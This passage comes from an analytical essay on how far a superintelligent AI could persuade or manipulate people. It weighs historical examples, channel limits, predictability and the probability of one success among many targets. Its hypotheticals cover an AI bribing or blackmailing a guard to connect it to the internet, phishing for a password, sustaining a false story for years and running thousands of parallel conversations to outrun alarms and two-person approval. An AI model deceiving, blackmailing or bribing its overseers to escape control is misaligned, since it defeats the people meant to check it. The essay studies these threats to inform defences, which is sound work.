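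The New Atlantis gives some human examples of the same difficulty. Uber and Lyft drivers worked out how the companies' software set fares, then colluded to make prices surge. Public health authorities had far more information than ordinary Americans, but failed to get many of them to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. If an AI tried to manage people by predicting their behaviour, they would probably change it once they noticed.

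The essay's main example is Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022. Putin had secret services and a large budget, but he planned almost alone, and his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear about how Ukrainians would respond. The essay uses this to show that other people can defeat a clever planner, but the example equally shows that people who depended on a powerful man could mislead him because he had cut himself off from anyone who would contradict him.

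These examples are stronger evidence against plans that need a whole population to cooperate than against plans that need one person's password. According to the essay, they don't decisively refute the fear of an AI takeover. They suggest that a persuader at level 4a would face people who were deceiving it in return, some of them with their own AI systems.

### A narrow channel and an unpredictable listener

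A persuader that can only send text has few ways to give people what they want, which is the point of the comparison with half a chess set. By contrast, a car salesman can offer a test drive and an employer can offer a salary.

But ability can make up for a smaller handicap. A version of the chess program Leela, trained to play without one of its knights, has beaten grandmasters in fast games under that handicap. How much a text channel handicaps a persuader probably depends on how long the channel stays open and what the target hopes to get from it. A few hundred words from a stranger can do very little, but people would pay for years of good medical and financial advice, and the adviser can threaten to withdraw it. Many AI systems can also produce speech and video, and their users often connect them to the internet, so the channel is already wider than this objection assumes.

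Other sceptics doubt that anyone could predict people well enough to control them. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks because small errors grow, and a brain may be at least as hard to predict. If so, a persuader could not plan a conversation that would reliably lead someone to a particular act a month later.

This is a strong objection to level 5, but a persuader can adjust as it goes, so it doesn't need to predict far ahead. In a conversation, it can judge from each of the target's replies whether it is getting closer to what it wants. The objection is stronger when the persuader gets little feedback, or when the target can fake it, as some of Milgram's participants did by claiming to give stronger shocks than they really gave.

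Differences between people could also protect them, since words that move one person may not move another, but so far these differences seem to matter less than one might expect. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about its target made it only slightly more persuasive, and Coppock's work suggests that people respond in broadly similar ways. If that is right, tailoring appeals to each person may add little at level 4a, and an appeal that worked on one person could work on many others.

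### What evolution has already done

People have long gained mates, allies and status by talking, and hardly any have gained them by doing advanced mathematics. Evolution has therefore probably improved human persuasion much more than human mathematical ability. Some people infer that it will be harder for AI to surpass us at persuasion than at mathematics, because we are already closer to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

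But evolution favoured people who left more descendants, not the best possible persuaders. A brain that produced slightly better speeches might have needed too much food or made birth too dangerous. Evolution also improved human running, yet cars are much faster. An AI system could learn from millions of conversations, far more than a person can learn from in a lifetime. The AI victories over coached debaters confirm that some improvement on human persuaders was possible, although the AI won by delivering more facts, which may be easier to improve than charm.

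Listeners evolved alongside persuaders, and better persuasion would probably have led to better epistemic vigilance. But today's adults inherit defences against human persuaders, who get tired, forget what they said last month and can hold only one serious conversation at a time. A persuader without these weaknesses might get past checks that work well on people. An AI might, for instance, keep a false story consistent for ten years, when most human liars would have contradicted themselves much sooner.

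### One success in a thousand attempts

Even a persuader who nearly always fails can expect to succeed with somebody if it approaches enough people. If it has a chance p of success with each of n targets, and the targets respond independently, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a persuader has a 0.5% chance of success with each of 1,000 targets, its chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and it should expect about five successes. Its chance with any one target named in advance is still 0.5%, so it is extremely unreliable in the demanding sense.

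The relevant figure depends on what the persuader needs. If any employee's password would do, it is 99%. If the persuader needs a particular judge's verdict, it has a 0.5% chance, and success with 999 other people won't help unless one of them can influence the judge. If the persuader approached the judge 1,000 times, those attempts would not be independent. Someone who has refused nine times has usually made up her mind, although a few people eventually give in to stop the pestering.

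The 99% figure also assumes that the targets' responses are independent and that nobody warns anyone else. These invented cases all keep a 0.5% average chance of success for a target the persuader reaches before anyone has raised an alarm:

| Assumption about the 1,000 targets | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| They respond independently | 99% |
| The persuader has one trick, with a 5% chance that it works on a tenth of people and a 95% chance that it works on nobody | 5% |
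| They all respond in exactly the same way | 0.5% |
| They respond independently, but 1% of those who refuse raise an alarm that stops the persuader | 33% |
| The same, but 10% of those who refuse raise the alarm | 5% |

In the last two cases, the persuader approaches people one at a time, so an early alarm protects everyone it hasn't yet approached. If it could talk to all 1,000 at once, the alarms would come too late, and its chance of success would return to 99%. AI systems can hold thousands of conversations at once, which human fraudsters cannot do without a large staff. With AI, failed conversations also waste little effort, which matters a great deal in Herley's model of scam letters.

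A trick that works on many people for the same reason is less likely to succeed at all but more dangerous if it does. In the second case, it would win over about 100 people at once. This weakens the common precaution of requiring two people to approve anything important. Suppose the 1,000 targets work in 500 pairs, and the persuader must win over both members of a pair. If everyone responds independently, the persuader has about a 1.2% chance of winning over at least one pair. With the single trick, the chance is about 5%, because whatever fools one member may well fool the other. Two approvers therefore give better protection if they have different training, information and advisers.

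### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some people who say that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything include bribery, blackmail and drugs among its methods. Suppose an AI makes a guard a genuine offer of £1 million to connect it to the internet, and he accepts. He understood the deal, so this is not manipulation as defined at the start. If the AI instead threatened to reveal his affair, philosophers who define manipulation as pressure might count the threat, while those who define it as trickery would not. They could all agree that the guard would connect the AI and disagree only about whether to call the threat manipulation.

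The same confusion affects level 3. If an AI ran a company better than any human manager, it could gain enormous influence over the staff without misleading them, because they would have seen good results from doing as it said. Someone who counts this influence as superhuman persuasion will think level 3 is much easier to reach than someone who has speeches in mind.

The politician's case involves a dispute about words and a dispute about facts. The first is whether an AI is "really" lying when it shows her only true but one-sided evidence, and the answer makes no difference to the adviser who loses his job. The second is whether she would discover the omission and whether a rival AI would point it out.

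Researchers could investigate some of the factual questions without a superintelligence. For example, they could test whether combining great persuaders would help much by having the same group of people talk to several persuaders with very different styles, each making the same modest request. If the people who refused one persuader nearly always refused the others, combining all the persuaders' talents in one system would add little.
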